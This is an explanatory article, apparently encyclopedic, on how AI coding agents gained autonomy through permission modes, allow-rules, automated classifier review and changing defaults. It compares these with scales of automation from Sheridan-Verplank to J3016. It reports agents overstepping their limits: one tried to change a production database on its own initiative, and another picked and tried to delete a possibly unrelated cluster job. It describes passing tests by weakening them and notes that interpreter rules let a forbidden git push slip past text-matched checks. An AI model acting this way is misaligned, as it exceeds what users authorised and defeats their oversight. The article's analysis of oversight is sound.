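# When Assistive AI Becomes Autonomous in Software Work

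## What is the difference between an AI that suggests and one that acts?

AI coding tools are programs that help people write, test and run software. Nearly all current ones are built on large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. The first widely used tools only suggested text. A programmer read it, decided whether to keep it, and did everything else, such as saving the file, running the program and putting it on a server. Many of today's tools can do those things too. They can carry out dozens of steps in a row, and a person may check the work only at the end.

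GitHub Copilot began in 2021 by completing lines of code. Under the same name, it now also has an "agent mode", which *Agentic Education* (2026) describes as editing several files and using the terminal on its own. Two people who both "use an AI assistant" at work may therefore have quite different jobs, one writing code with some help and the other supervising a tool that writes it.

### From completion to chat to agents

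*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates the completion tools to 2019 to 2023, starting with Deep TabNine. These tools predicted the next lines, or the rest of a function, inside the programmer's editor. According to *Programming by Chat* (2026), the original Copilot used only a single file or the code around the cursor, and it did not run code. Chat assistants followed, beginning with ChatGPT in November 2022. They could explain an error or write a longer piece of code, but the developer still had to copy everything from the chat window into the project, so the code didn't change unless somebody changed it.

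An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing a step, taking it with a tool and reading the result, so the user doesn't have to carry out each step. AutoGPT, one of the first attempts, could write files and try again in March 2023, but the models of the time were too weak to sustain this work. The best of them solved 1.96% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. Models then improved, and in November 2024 the Model Context Protocol gave agents a common way to reach outside tools. Since then, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), coding agents have begun to submit changes in the background, and some app builders create and deploy complete applications.

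Developers have adopted AI agents quickly, though surveys disagree about how quickly. In *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 59% used AI agents at work in late April 2026, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey. Most of the growth came from daily users, whose share rose from 14% to 37%. The share who used only non-autonomous AI tools and had no plans for agents fell from 37% to 16%. But the share using no AI at all rose from 14% to 21%. This odd result suggests that the two samples differ in who answered, so the near-doubling in agent use is a rough figure.

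JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports far higher use. Of the more than 15,000 professional developers the company surveyed between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains sells agents, but it weighted its sample to resemble the world's developers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow's annual survey relies on volunteers recruited mainly through the site's own channels. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the samples and how much from what people count as an agent. Even by the lower figure, most developers use agents.

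Developers use these tools for only part of what they can do. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

### The agent loop

A developer types "fix the failing test". Anthropic's *Agent loop*, part of the documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, traces a nearly identical request, about a file called auth.ts. It goes like this:

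1. **Goal.** The program sends the model the request, together with a list of available tools and the conversation so far.
2. **Choice of step.** The model replies. Its reply may include a request to use a tool, in this case to run the project's tests.
3. **Tool call.** The program around the model runs the command.
4. **Result.** The output goes back to the model: three tests fail.
5. **Next step.** The model asks to read auth.ts and its test file, then asks for an edit to auth.ts and another test run. All three tests pass.

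The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call in it, here a sentence announcing that the bug is fixed. This took four passes. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and unless the developer has set a limit on passes or spending, the model's own output determines when the work is over. (OpenAI puts the same loop "at the heart of every AI agent" in OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, but the vocabulary differs in a way that can mislead. For Anthropic a "turn" is one pass through the loop. For OpenAI it is the whole journey from the user's message to the final reply, however many commands ran in between.)

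The model only produces text. The surrounding program uses that text to change files, and adding that program takes considerable work. The software company Zup found this out in early 2024, when its editor extensions could answer questions and suggest code but could not edit files or run commands. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that letting them do both in a loop would have required substantial changes across the whole product, so Zup built a separate agent outside it.

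A *suggestion* is an output that changes nothing outside the conversation until a person accepts it or carries it out. An *action* is a step in which the system itself changes files, data, accounts or running services. The edit to auth.ts in step 5 is an action. Reading the two files is a tool call but not an action, because nothing changes. Running the tests is usually harmless, but some test suites write to a database or call a live service, so whether running them counts as an action depends on what the tests do.

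The same output can be both a suggestion and the product of many actions. A pull request, for example, is a proposed set of changes to a shared project, and nothing enters the project until someone merges it. But an agent may have run commands for an hour before opening it. Pull requests from agents are common. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count by Li and colleagues of more than 456,000 from five leading agents in six months.

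It is also hard to tell from the conversation alone whether an AI is suggesting or acting. An agent ends its turn with an ordinary chat message, such as a note that it has added the file the user wanted, but OpenAI observes that the main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine.

Some agents also delegate work to other agents. An *orchestrator* divides a task among *subagents*. For the failing test, one might look for the cause while another writes the fix. A subagent in Claude Code returns only its final response, so the orchestrator works from a summary, and the developer may read a summary of that. Delegation can also obscure what the user authorised, because inside the subagent the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that every delegated task therefore looks fully authorised by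 the user, even when the orchestrator came up with it alone.

### Where a person can step in

Between steps 2 and 3 of the loop, the program has received the model's request but has not yet run it. The program can run the request, block it, or show a *permission prompt*, which is a request for a person to allow or refuse that one action. A *permission mode* is a setting that determines which actions need approval and who or what gives it.

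Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists several modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the person. A bypass mode removes nearly all prompts and checks. In plan mode, the agent suggests changes in a written plan without editing the source code, but it can still run commands to explore, and the person can approve the plan and let it start editing with one keystroke.

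The three cases below show what happens after the test fails. The first is a chat assistant with no tools, the second resembles Manual mode, and the third resembles the bypass.

| Step | Propose only | Ask before each action | Run freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | The developer runs them and pastes in the output | The agent asks; the developer allows it | The agent runs them |
| Read the files | The developer pastes them in | The agent reads them without a prompt | The agent reads them |
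| Change auth.ts | The model prints new lines; the developer copies them across | The agent shows the edit; the developer allows it | The agent makes the edit |
| Run the tests again | The developer runs them | The agent asks; the developer allows it | The agent runs them |
| What the developer has to decide | Whether to use each piece of text, and how | Yes or no, three times | Whether to accept the finished work |

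The code may be identical in all three cases, so someone who opened auth.ts later might not be able to tell which setting had produced it.

What differs is when a person could have noticed something wrong. "Fix the failing test" is an ambiguous request. The developer presumably wants the code repaired so that the test passes, but one can also make a test pass by weakening the test. With a chat assistant, the developer sees which of these the model has in mind before anything changes. Under the second setting, the edit prompt shows it, to anyone who reads the prompt. An agent that runs freely leaves the evidence in the changed files, for whoever looks there. (In auto mode Claude Code's classifier blocks, by default, edits that disable a test guarding security behaviour such as login. It covers that particular trick. The bypass mode has no such check.)

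The three settings also differ in the side effects that can occur while the AI works. A command can delete data without changing the code, and reading a file can expose a password. Even a careful review of the finished change will not reveal these problems.

### Able, allowed, checked

People often run together three separate facts about a system like this.

One difference is what the AI is *able* to do, which depends on its tools and on what the machine can reach. An agent on a laptop with credentials for a company's live database can alter that database, even if nobody intended it to. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent tried to change a production database on its own initiative. A sandbox reduces what an agent can do by limiting which files and networks its commands can touch, while a permission prompt leaves that capacity unchanged and only requires approval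 before the agent uses it.

The surrounding program, rather than the model, determines what the system may do *without asking*, through its modes and rules. Anthropic warns that telling the agent to leave the database alone affects what the model tries but generally doesn't change what Claude Code permits. Auto mode is a partial exception, because its classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block the action. Permission also doesn't reliably indicate what the person *wanted*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more, recommends that permission systems distinguish between the two. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could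 have belonged to someone else.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions does not ensure that they check those actions closely. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making unapproved system changes, but the figure doesn't measure how closely they reviewed each request. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both code review and action approval. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The study counts file reads as actions, so the 61% could include developers who approve reads without close review but study every shell command. Still, the result shows that developers who review code carefully do not reliably review agent actions with the same care.

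*Stated autonomy* is what a product's name, label or documentation says the system does on its own. It mostly describes what the system is able to do, or what it may do without asking, and it can go out of date. For example, Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode opens by explaining that Claude Code asks for approval by default before running commands or changing files, but in current versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. The mode that asks for approval is still called "default" in the configuration files.

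*Actual autonomy* is what the system does between one point of real human judgement and the next. Judgement is real only if someone looks at what is about to happen, or has just happened, while they can still refuse or undo it. The chat assistant has no actual autonomy because it does nothing between the developer's decisions. The actual autonomy of an agent that runs freely covers the whole task, and extends further if nobody reads the result and the next request builds on it.

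In the middle setting, an agent's autonomy depends on whether the developer reviews its proposals. Suppose two developers are both in Manual mode. One reads the proposed edit to auth.ts, notices that it also loosens a password check, and refuses it. The other is on a call and presses Enter three times without reading, so the agent is acting alone from the first command to the last. If the edit had been good, both would have ended up with the same file and the same three approvals in the log, which would not show who had reviewed the edit.

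## How do scales of automation say who is in charge?

Anthropic's manual mode and auto mode are two ways of dividing work between a person and a machine. Engineers have described such divisions more generally since the 1970s, usually with a *scale of automation*, an ordered list that runs from the person doing nearly everything to the machine doing nearly everything. Four schemes matter most for coding agents. They are based on different ideas of what it means to be in charge, so an agent can look closely supervised on one and nearly independent on another.

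### Ten levels for one decision

The oldest comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance to search for objects and handle them. The ten levels are, in paraphrase:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
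3. The computer also recommends one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
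9. The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

From level 2 to level 4, the computer only offers suggestions. At level 5 it can act, but only after a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person objects. A person's silence therefore prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Someone who leaves to get coffee would return to find the job not yet started at level 5 and finished at level 6.

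Above that line, the levels differ mostly in what the person finds out afterwards. This matters because somebody who doesn't know what the machine did can't undo it.

The ten levels describe a single decision, but a real task contains many, and later researchers tried to address this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the development from the undersea scale, through a model of separate stages and the levels for self-driving cars, to the scale for AI agents that it adopts.

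### Four stages of work

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation. For a failing test, the stages would be:

1. acquiring information, such as running the test and reading the relevant files;
2. analysing it, which here means working out why the test fails;
3. selecting an action from the possible repairs;
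4. carrying it out by changing the file.

The level of automation can vary widely between stages of the same task. A chat assistant without tools may do all the analysis and recommend a fix, but it gathers almost no information by itself and takes no action.

The result is a profile of four levels instead of one number. This helps because a person can keep the final decision and still depend on the machine for everything they know about it. If an agent has read the wrong files, a developer who carefully considers its proposed edit still relies on the agent's picture of the problem. On the undersea scale, this is level 5, the same as if the developer had investigated the bug alone and asked the computer only for a repair.

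### Who responds when the system fails

The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard engineers usually call J3016, has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation).

At Levels 0 to 2 a person is driving. The car may control its speed or its steering, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver has to supervise it throughout. From Level 3 upward the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who or what performs the *fallback*, the response needed when the system fails or can't continue. SAE International asks in its slides on the standard whether the driver will act as fallback if the vehicle or the feature is not operating normally.

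At Level 3, the system relies on a "fallback-ready user". Following J3016, FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) defines this user as someone who is qualified and able to drive, and who is receptive to requests to intervene and to evident failures. (DDT is the standard's abbreviation for the dynamic driving task.) Systems at Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on such a user.

Level 3 is awkward because a car can't realistically hand control to its user in the middle of an emergency, according to an interview about the 2021 revision in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). The car has to manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation before handing over. A Level 3 car may sometimes pull over to the shoulder on its own, but it isn't guaranteed to, whereas a Level 4 car has to perform the fallback automatically.

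The standard assigns a level to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. This carries over well to software, where one coding tool can run in different permission modes on the same afternoon.

The other detail is that J3016 defines a person's "role" as what the design expects of them, whatever they actually do. A driver who turns on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it", as SAE International puts it. This is a sensible rule for a standard, since otherwise a car's level would rise whenever its driver stopped paying attention. But it means that a J3016 level shows who *ought* to be paying attention. The level is a form of stated autonomy, and when the driver isn't looking, the car has more actual autonomy than its level suggests.

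### Five jobs for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the newest of the four scales, which names each of its five levels after the user's role. The essay illustrates every level with the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who does the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The user and the agent agree on a plan, split it and work in parallel, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant* and the agent leads. The agent asks which literature to explore further, and the user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but may have no way to take control directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent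 contacts only when it gets stuck or needs a password or a sign-off. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is easy to miss, because at both the agent does most of the work and sometimes asks the user a question. The levels differ in what the agent asks. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent may ask the user what it should contain. A level 4 agent picks a format itself and asks the user, as approver, to confirm it. If the user refuses, the agent offers other formats to choose from.

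The same role name can describe the user on one scale and the AI on another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists Feng and colleagues' scale alongside a rival one, where a "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a human calls on it. At Feng and colleagues' "user as consultant" level, the agent takes the initiative. Product names can also mislead. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at level 2, even though the operator on their scale is the human at level 1. They also find the "copilot" metaphor apt for level 1, though GitHub Copilot's agent mode hardly belongs there.

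The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision.

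It seems right that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and the worked example supports this, since the agent keeps the same model, tools and computer at all five levels. This is also a useful corrective to the idea that better models must run with less oversight. However, autonomy and capability are harder to separate in measurement. To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose running it without help and adding user involvement until its success rate passes a threshold. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. Under that test, replacing the model with a better one could raise the agent's level without any redesign, because the test measures how much help the agent needs rather than how much its designers make it ask for.

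### One coding agent on four scales

Claude Code, repairing the failing test in auth.ts, makes a convenient example. J3016 covers only road vehicles, so its row is an analogy.

| Scale | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 for the edit: the agent makes it if the developer approves | Level 7 for the edit: the agent makes it and reports |
| Four stages | The agent gathers, analyses and proposes, then carries out the edit after a yes | The agent does all four |
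| J3016 | Like Level 2: the developer supervises throughout | Like Level 3: the developer is needed if something goes wrong |
| Feng and colleagues | Approver, but with far more requests than usual | Between approver and observer |

None of these placements fits exactly. In Manual mode, the edit is at level 5 of the undersea scale, but the agent reads files without asking, which is level 7. Its closing message is nearer level 9 because the model chooses what to mention, though a developer who opens the full record of the session brings it back to level 8. In auto mode, a second model can block an action, but level 6 requires that a person have time to object. A developer may be able to interrupt the agent, but that doesn't guarantee a warning in time to object.

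The comparison with cars fails at the handover. A Level 3 car has to get through the emergency before it hands over control. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to leave the files consistent and the services running before it asks for help. Stopping doesn't achieve that, because an agent that halts halfway through a database change may leave things worse than if it had finished.

The scale for AI agents has problems at its top two levels. At level 5, users can't give the agent any input and can only switch it off. Claude Code's user can type a new instruction, even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Read literally, then, the scale excludes from level 5 an agent that works all night while its user sleeps, because the user could have woken up and typed something. Feng and colleagues placed the coding agents Devin and SWE-agent at level 4 in 2025. That level covers both an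 agent whose user studies each request and one whose user approves everything unread, although their essay raises "rubber stamping" as an open problem.

### Two agents that won't line up

People still want a single answer about which agent is more autonomous. The nearest measure in human factors research is the *degree of automation*, which combines how many stages a machine covers with how fully it covers each one. A system has a higher degree than an otherwise identical one if it has a higher level of automation at one stage, or if it automates a later stage as well as the earlier ones.

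Now take two imaginary agents that look after a company's website. The investigator reads all the code and logs and works out in detail why the site is slow. Then it lists several repairs, and it carries one out only when an engineer picks it. The restarter watches a single alarm and matches it against a short list of known faults. It chooses a command and runs it without asking anybody. Suppose 0 stands for no automation at a stage and 3 for full automation:

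| Stage | Investigator | Restarter |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 3 | 1 |
| Analysing it | 3 | 1 |
| Selecting an action | 1 | 3 |
| Carrying it out | 1 | 3 |

Without further assumptions, one agent ranks above the other only if it scores at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more, and neither agent does. Adding up the columns gives each agent 8, which would make them equally automated, even though only one of them can take the website down overnight with no one awake. Which one ranks higher therefore depends entirely on the weights. The restarter leads by 11 to 9 if the last stage counts double, and the investigator leads by the same score if analysis counts double instead.

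Better weights wouldn't solve this, because the numbers only give an order. A 3 is more than a 1, but not necessarily three times as much, and a step up in analysis isn't necessarily equal to a step up in action. Linda Onnasch and colleagues, who used the degree of automation to combine 18 experiments in 2014, acknowledged this limit. Comparing a system that is highly automated at the early stages with one that is highly automated at the late stages would require units of measurement for both stages and levels, and they doubted that such units were possible. They could still rank the systems they studied because none of the 18 experiments involved such a pair.

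Which agent is more worrying depends on the kind of harm. The restarter can do damage before anybody notices. The investigator can't do much by itself, but an engineer who relies on its diagnosis may confidently choose from a list of repairs that are all wrong.

### Are levels worth having?

Some critics want to drop levels. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2012 that studies of levels of autonomy had not helped designers much. It objected that levels draw attention to the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. It also doubted that one level could describe a system for an entire mission. Feng and colleagues' scale partly avoids the first objection because it starts from the user. The second still applies whenever someone assigns a product a single fixed level.

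Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator on several airlines that began with strictly defined levels of automation in a simple hierarchy. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the resulting combinations don't fit a single ranking. Some of the airlines later dropped the hierarchy and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. A coding agent's permission mode, sandbox and subagents combine in much the same way.

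A technical group on oil drilling automation had discussed two published scales over five or six meetings. At a 2014 workshop, a speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

The most direct evidence comes from a 1998 experiment in a nuclear control-room simulator, for which two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, later tried to check this sorting against records of how many automatic devices had been active, for how long, and how often operators had stepped in. None of the many formulas they tried reproduced the experts' judgement, and they could give a scenario almost any level by changing the formula. They had only six scenarios, and they call their own reading pessimistic. But the same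 thing could easily happen with coding agents. If one run reads 200 files unprompted and asks before its only edit, while another reads five files and deploys to a live service unprompted, a count of unprompted steps makes the first run look far more autonomous.

Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that levels predict human performance poorly in complex work. They note that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 review used participants who weren't students. But they accept that levels may support useful predictions for simple work.

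David Kaber, a human factors researcher, defends levels of automation against Jamieson and Skraaning, though he has criticised levels himself. His lead paper for a journal's special issue on the subject acknowledges objections such as that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes", according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber would still keep them. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he argues that levels are handy, that human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that SAE's adoption of a scale shows their usefulness. The two critics reply that lacking a replacement is no reason to keep a theory that doesn't work, and that SAE's scale, J3016, is a simplification agreed on by interested parties. For instance, it leaves out automatic emergency braking because that acts only momentarily.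 *Driving Into the Future* is otherwise critical of the SAE levels but acknowledges that they have clear uses.

The two sides are partly discussing different uses of a scale. Predicting how well people will perform at level 4 requires evidence, which is thin for complex work, while describing a choice requires much less. A team choosing between Manual and auto mode for its coding agent is comparing the same model with the same tools, and auto mode has at least as much automation at every stage. A scale therefore ranks the two modes clearly and helps the team describe what it would give up in auto mode, which is the developer's approval before each edit. If the team were choosing between the investigator and the restarter, it would do better to compare the two profiles stage by stage and ignore the total.

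## How do settings and defaults let an agent act without asking?

An agent can gain autonomy without the developer comparing modes. Some developers grant it gradually through their answers to permission prompts. Others get a more autonomous agent when the company that makes the tool changes the default.

### What one "don't ask again" permits

Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts is in Manual mode and needs to run the project's tests with `npm test` (npm is a tool that runs scripts in JavaScript projects). In Anthropic's example of the permission prompt, the developer can answer yes, no, yes with a switch to auto mode, or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *".

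That option creates an *allow-rule*, a saved instruction that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. Claude Code saves this one for the whole repository, so it also applies in later sessions there. (Permission to edit files, by contrast, lasts only until the session ends.)

The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers `npm test` with any options after it. The command runs whatever the project's settings list under "test", which is normally the code in the test files, and the agent can edit those files. In Manual mode it has to ask before each edit, but a new test looks harmless. A developer who allows the edit will see no second prompt when the code runs, so the rule in effect permits any code that gets into the project's tests.

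Many developers would accept that in exchange for not approving every test run. Rules for an *interpreter*, a program such as python or node that runs code in a particular language, are much broader. `python *` lets the agent run the project's scripts, but it also lets the agent write an entire program on the command line after the word "python". That program can delete a folder, send a file over the network or start any other program on the machine. A separate rule against `git push`, the command that uploads changes to a shared repository, may not prevent a push, because Claude Code checks rules against the text of the command and a Python program can do the push itself.

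| Allow-rule | Likely purpose | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| `git log *` | Read the project's history | That one git command, with any options |
| `git *` | Do routine work with git | Every git command, including those that discard work |
| `npm test *` | Run the tests | Any code in the test script or test files |
| `devbox run *` | Run tools in a prepared environment | Any command, including one that deletes the current folder |
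| `python *` | Run the project's scripts | Any program |

Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. This prevents hidden permissions, but the developer still has to know what a rule like `npm test *` can run. If the agent has joined several commands together, one click can save up to five rules. Teams can also share permission settings along with the code, so a new colleague may start with rules somebody else chose.

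Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI also let Codex, the company's coding agent, run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with no approvals or sandbox.

Frequent approval requests give users a reason to let an agent act without asking. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried GitHub Copilot's default setting and had to approve actions nine times in one test and 13 times in another. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may come from fatigue. A "don't ask again" button treats them that way by turning an answer about one command into a policy for the next month. Having users write rules more deliberately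 may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or using an automated reviewer.

### How common are broad permissions?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have interpreter rules that are practically equivalent.

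It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who made a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who made a rule made one with no real limits. If they are shares of those who made a rule, about half did so, which is still roughly a quarter of active users.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. The 62% includes anyone who clicked once, perhaps for a command as narrow as `git log`. The 25% counts sessions, so heavy users count for more, and some of those sessions may have run inside isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends using the mode. Anthropic published these numbers in a post arguing for fewer prompts. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a Claude Code user in Manual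 mode was approving each command.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic had published a larger study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions. They couldn't inspect the underlying conversations, so Claude classified them. In Claude Code they could follow whole sessions, and they compared users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions each had completed.

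Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic suggests that trust builds steadily and that some users are adjusting the product to their taste. But anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months before publication averaged about five a day. These users may have been unusual from the start, so the rise could partly reflect who keeps using Claude Code rather than how each person changes.

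Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn here is the agent's whole run from starting work to stopping, not a single pass through the loop.)

The researchers also timed the turns. The median length was about 45 seconds and barely changed, while the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 and then fell somewhat. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in less time. But the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause.

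Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but logs can't confirm it because they don't record whether anyone is watching.

Not all interruptions are oversight. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, but in 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions may also replace refusals that users would previously have given at a permission prompt. Both trends are averages over many people, so the users who auto-approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt often.

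Human involvement is hard to infer even from the content of a conversation. Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, had a human in the loop. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so they treat such estimates as an upper bound.

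### How automated review became the default

Auto mode began as an option. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for Team customers, who had to enable it with a special command. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that from 14 August it would be the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. What happened next depended on what each user had already set:

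- People who had never saved a default saw a notice in the product, and their new sessions started in auto mode.
- People who had saved a different default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch.
- Where a Team administrator had set a default for the organisation, nothing changed.

Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, and Anthropic promised to notify Enterprise administrators before changing that. By late November, Anthropic's documentation said that recent versions started interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. Sessions at organisations with a special configuration for US health data and unattended runs launched by scripts still start in Manual mode. In earlier versions, some unattended runs could start in auto mode, for example if a developer had turned off usage reporting.

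In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said that most other Claude apps would follow the next week on Pro, Max and Team plans. These include Cowork, an agent for general office tasks, so the change reached people who don't write software. Cowork calls the mode "Automatically approve". Anthropic's support page lists it as the default mode for new tasks on those plans. On Enterprise, an administrator has to turn that default on.

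Users who know about the change can easily opt out. In the terminal, Shift+Tab changes the mode for the current session, and a line in the user's settings file makes Manual the permanent default. Cowork has a mode selector, and administrators can change the starting mode or remove the automatic mode.

Besides removing prompts, the new default lets most edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, on the grounds that developers can review them later through version control. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. In the February study, Claude stopped to ask such questions more often than people interrupted it, so this affects one of the main ways people become involved in the work again.

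For some users, though, auto mode adds a check. While it is on, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow-rules, such as `python *`, so the classifier checks commands that used to run unreviewed. The rules return when the user leaves auto mode. A developer who switches back to Manual to be more careful may therefore get less review of Python commands, which can again run without a prompt or a classifier check.

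### Other tools' defaults

Codex starts in a mode called "Ask for approval". According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can read files, edit them and run commands within the project folder without asking. It asks the user before reaching outside the folder or using the network. A sandbox enforces that boundary. In the desktop app, users must enable automated review or full access in the settings before it appears in the menu, as OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") explains.

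Copilot in the VS Code editor starts with "Manual permissions", which asks about anything the user's approval settings don't already cover, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Users can instead choose a model as reviewer or allow everything, and a warning appears the first time they do. An easily missed exception is that the session always allows everything if a developer has the agent work in a separate *worktree*, a second working copy of the project. A worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the developer's, but it does not by itself stop a command from reaching the rest of the machine.

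Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, turns on automated review by default for new users and lets existing users opt in, according to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. By default, the agent can also read files outside the project without approval, according to Cursor's documentation.

| Tool | Starting setting | Runs with no review | Who or what reviews the rest |
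|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | Most reads and edits in the project | A classifier |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Reads, edits and routine commands in the project, without network access | The user |
| Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions | Common read-only commands and anything the user's settings approve | The user |
| Cursor, for new users | Auto-review | Actions on the user's allowlist and commands in the sandbox | A classifier |

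Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists a startup option and a keyboard shortcut, Ctrl+Y, that approve every action in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A user therefore has to turn on automatic approval.

The settings' names are a poor guide to how often the agent asks a person for approval. Under "Ask for approval", Codex could run the failing test, edit auth.ts and run the test again without prompting the user, as long as the tests don't need the network. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Codex's default gives the agent a lot of autonomy but limits what it can reach. Copilot's default relies more on the user's answers to prompts, and its sandbox is a separate setting.

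### When a setting doesn't do what it says

Agents don't always behave with the level of autonomy their documentation describes. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 by setting permissions and watching what happened.

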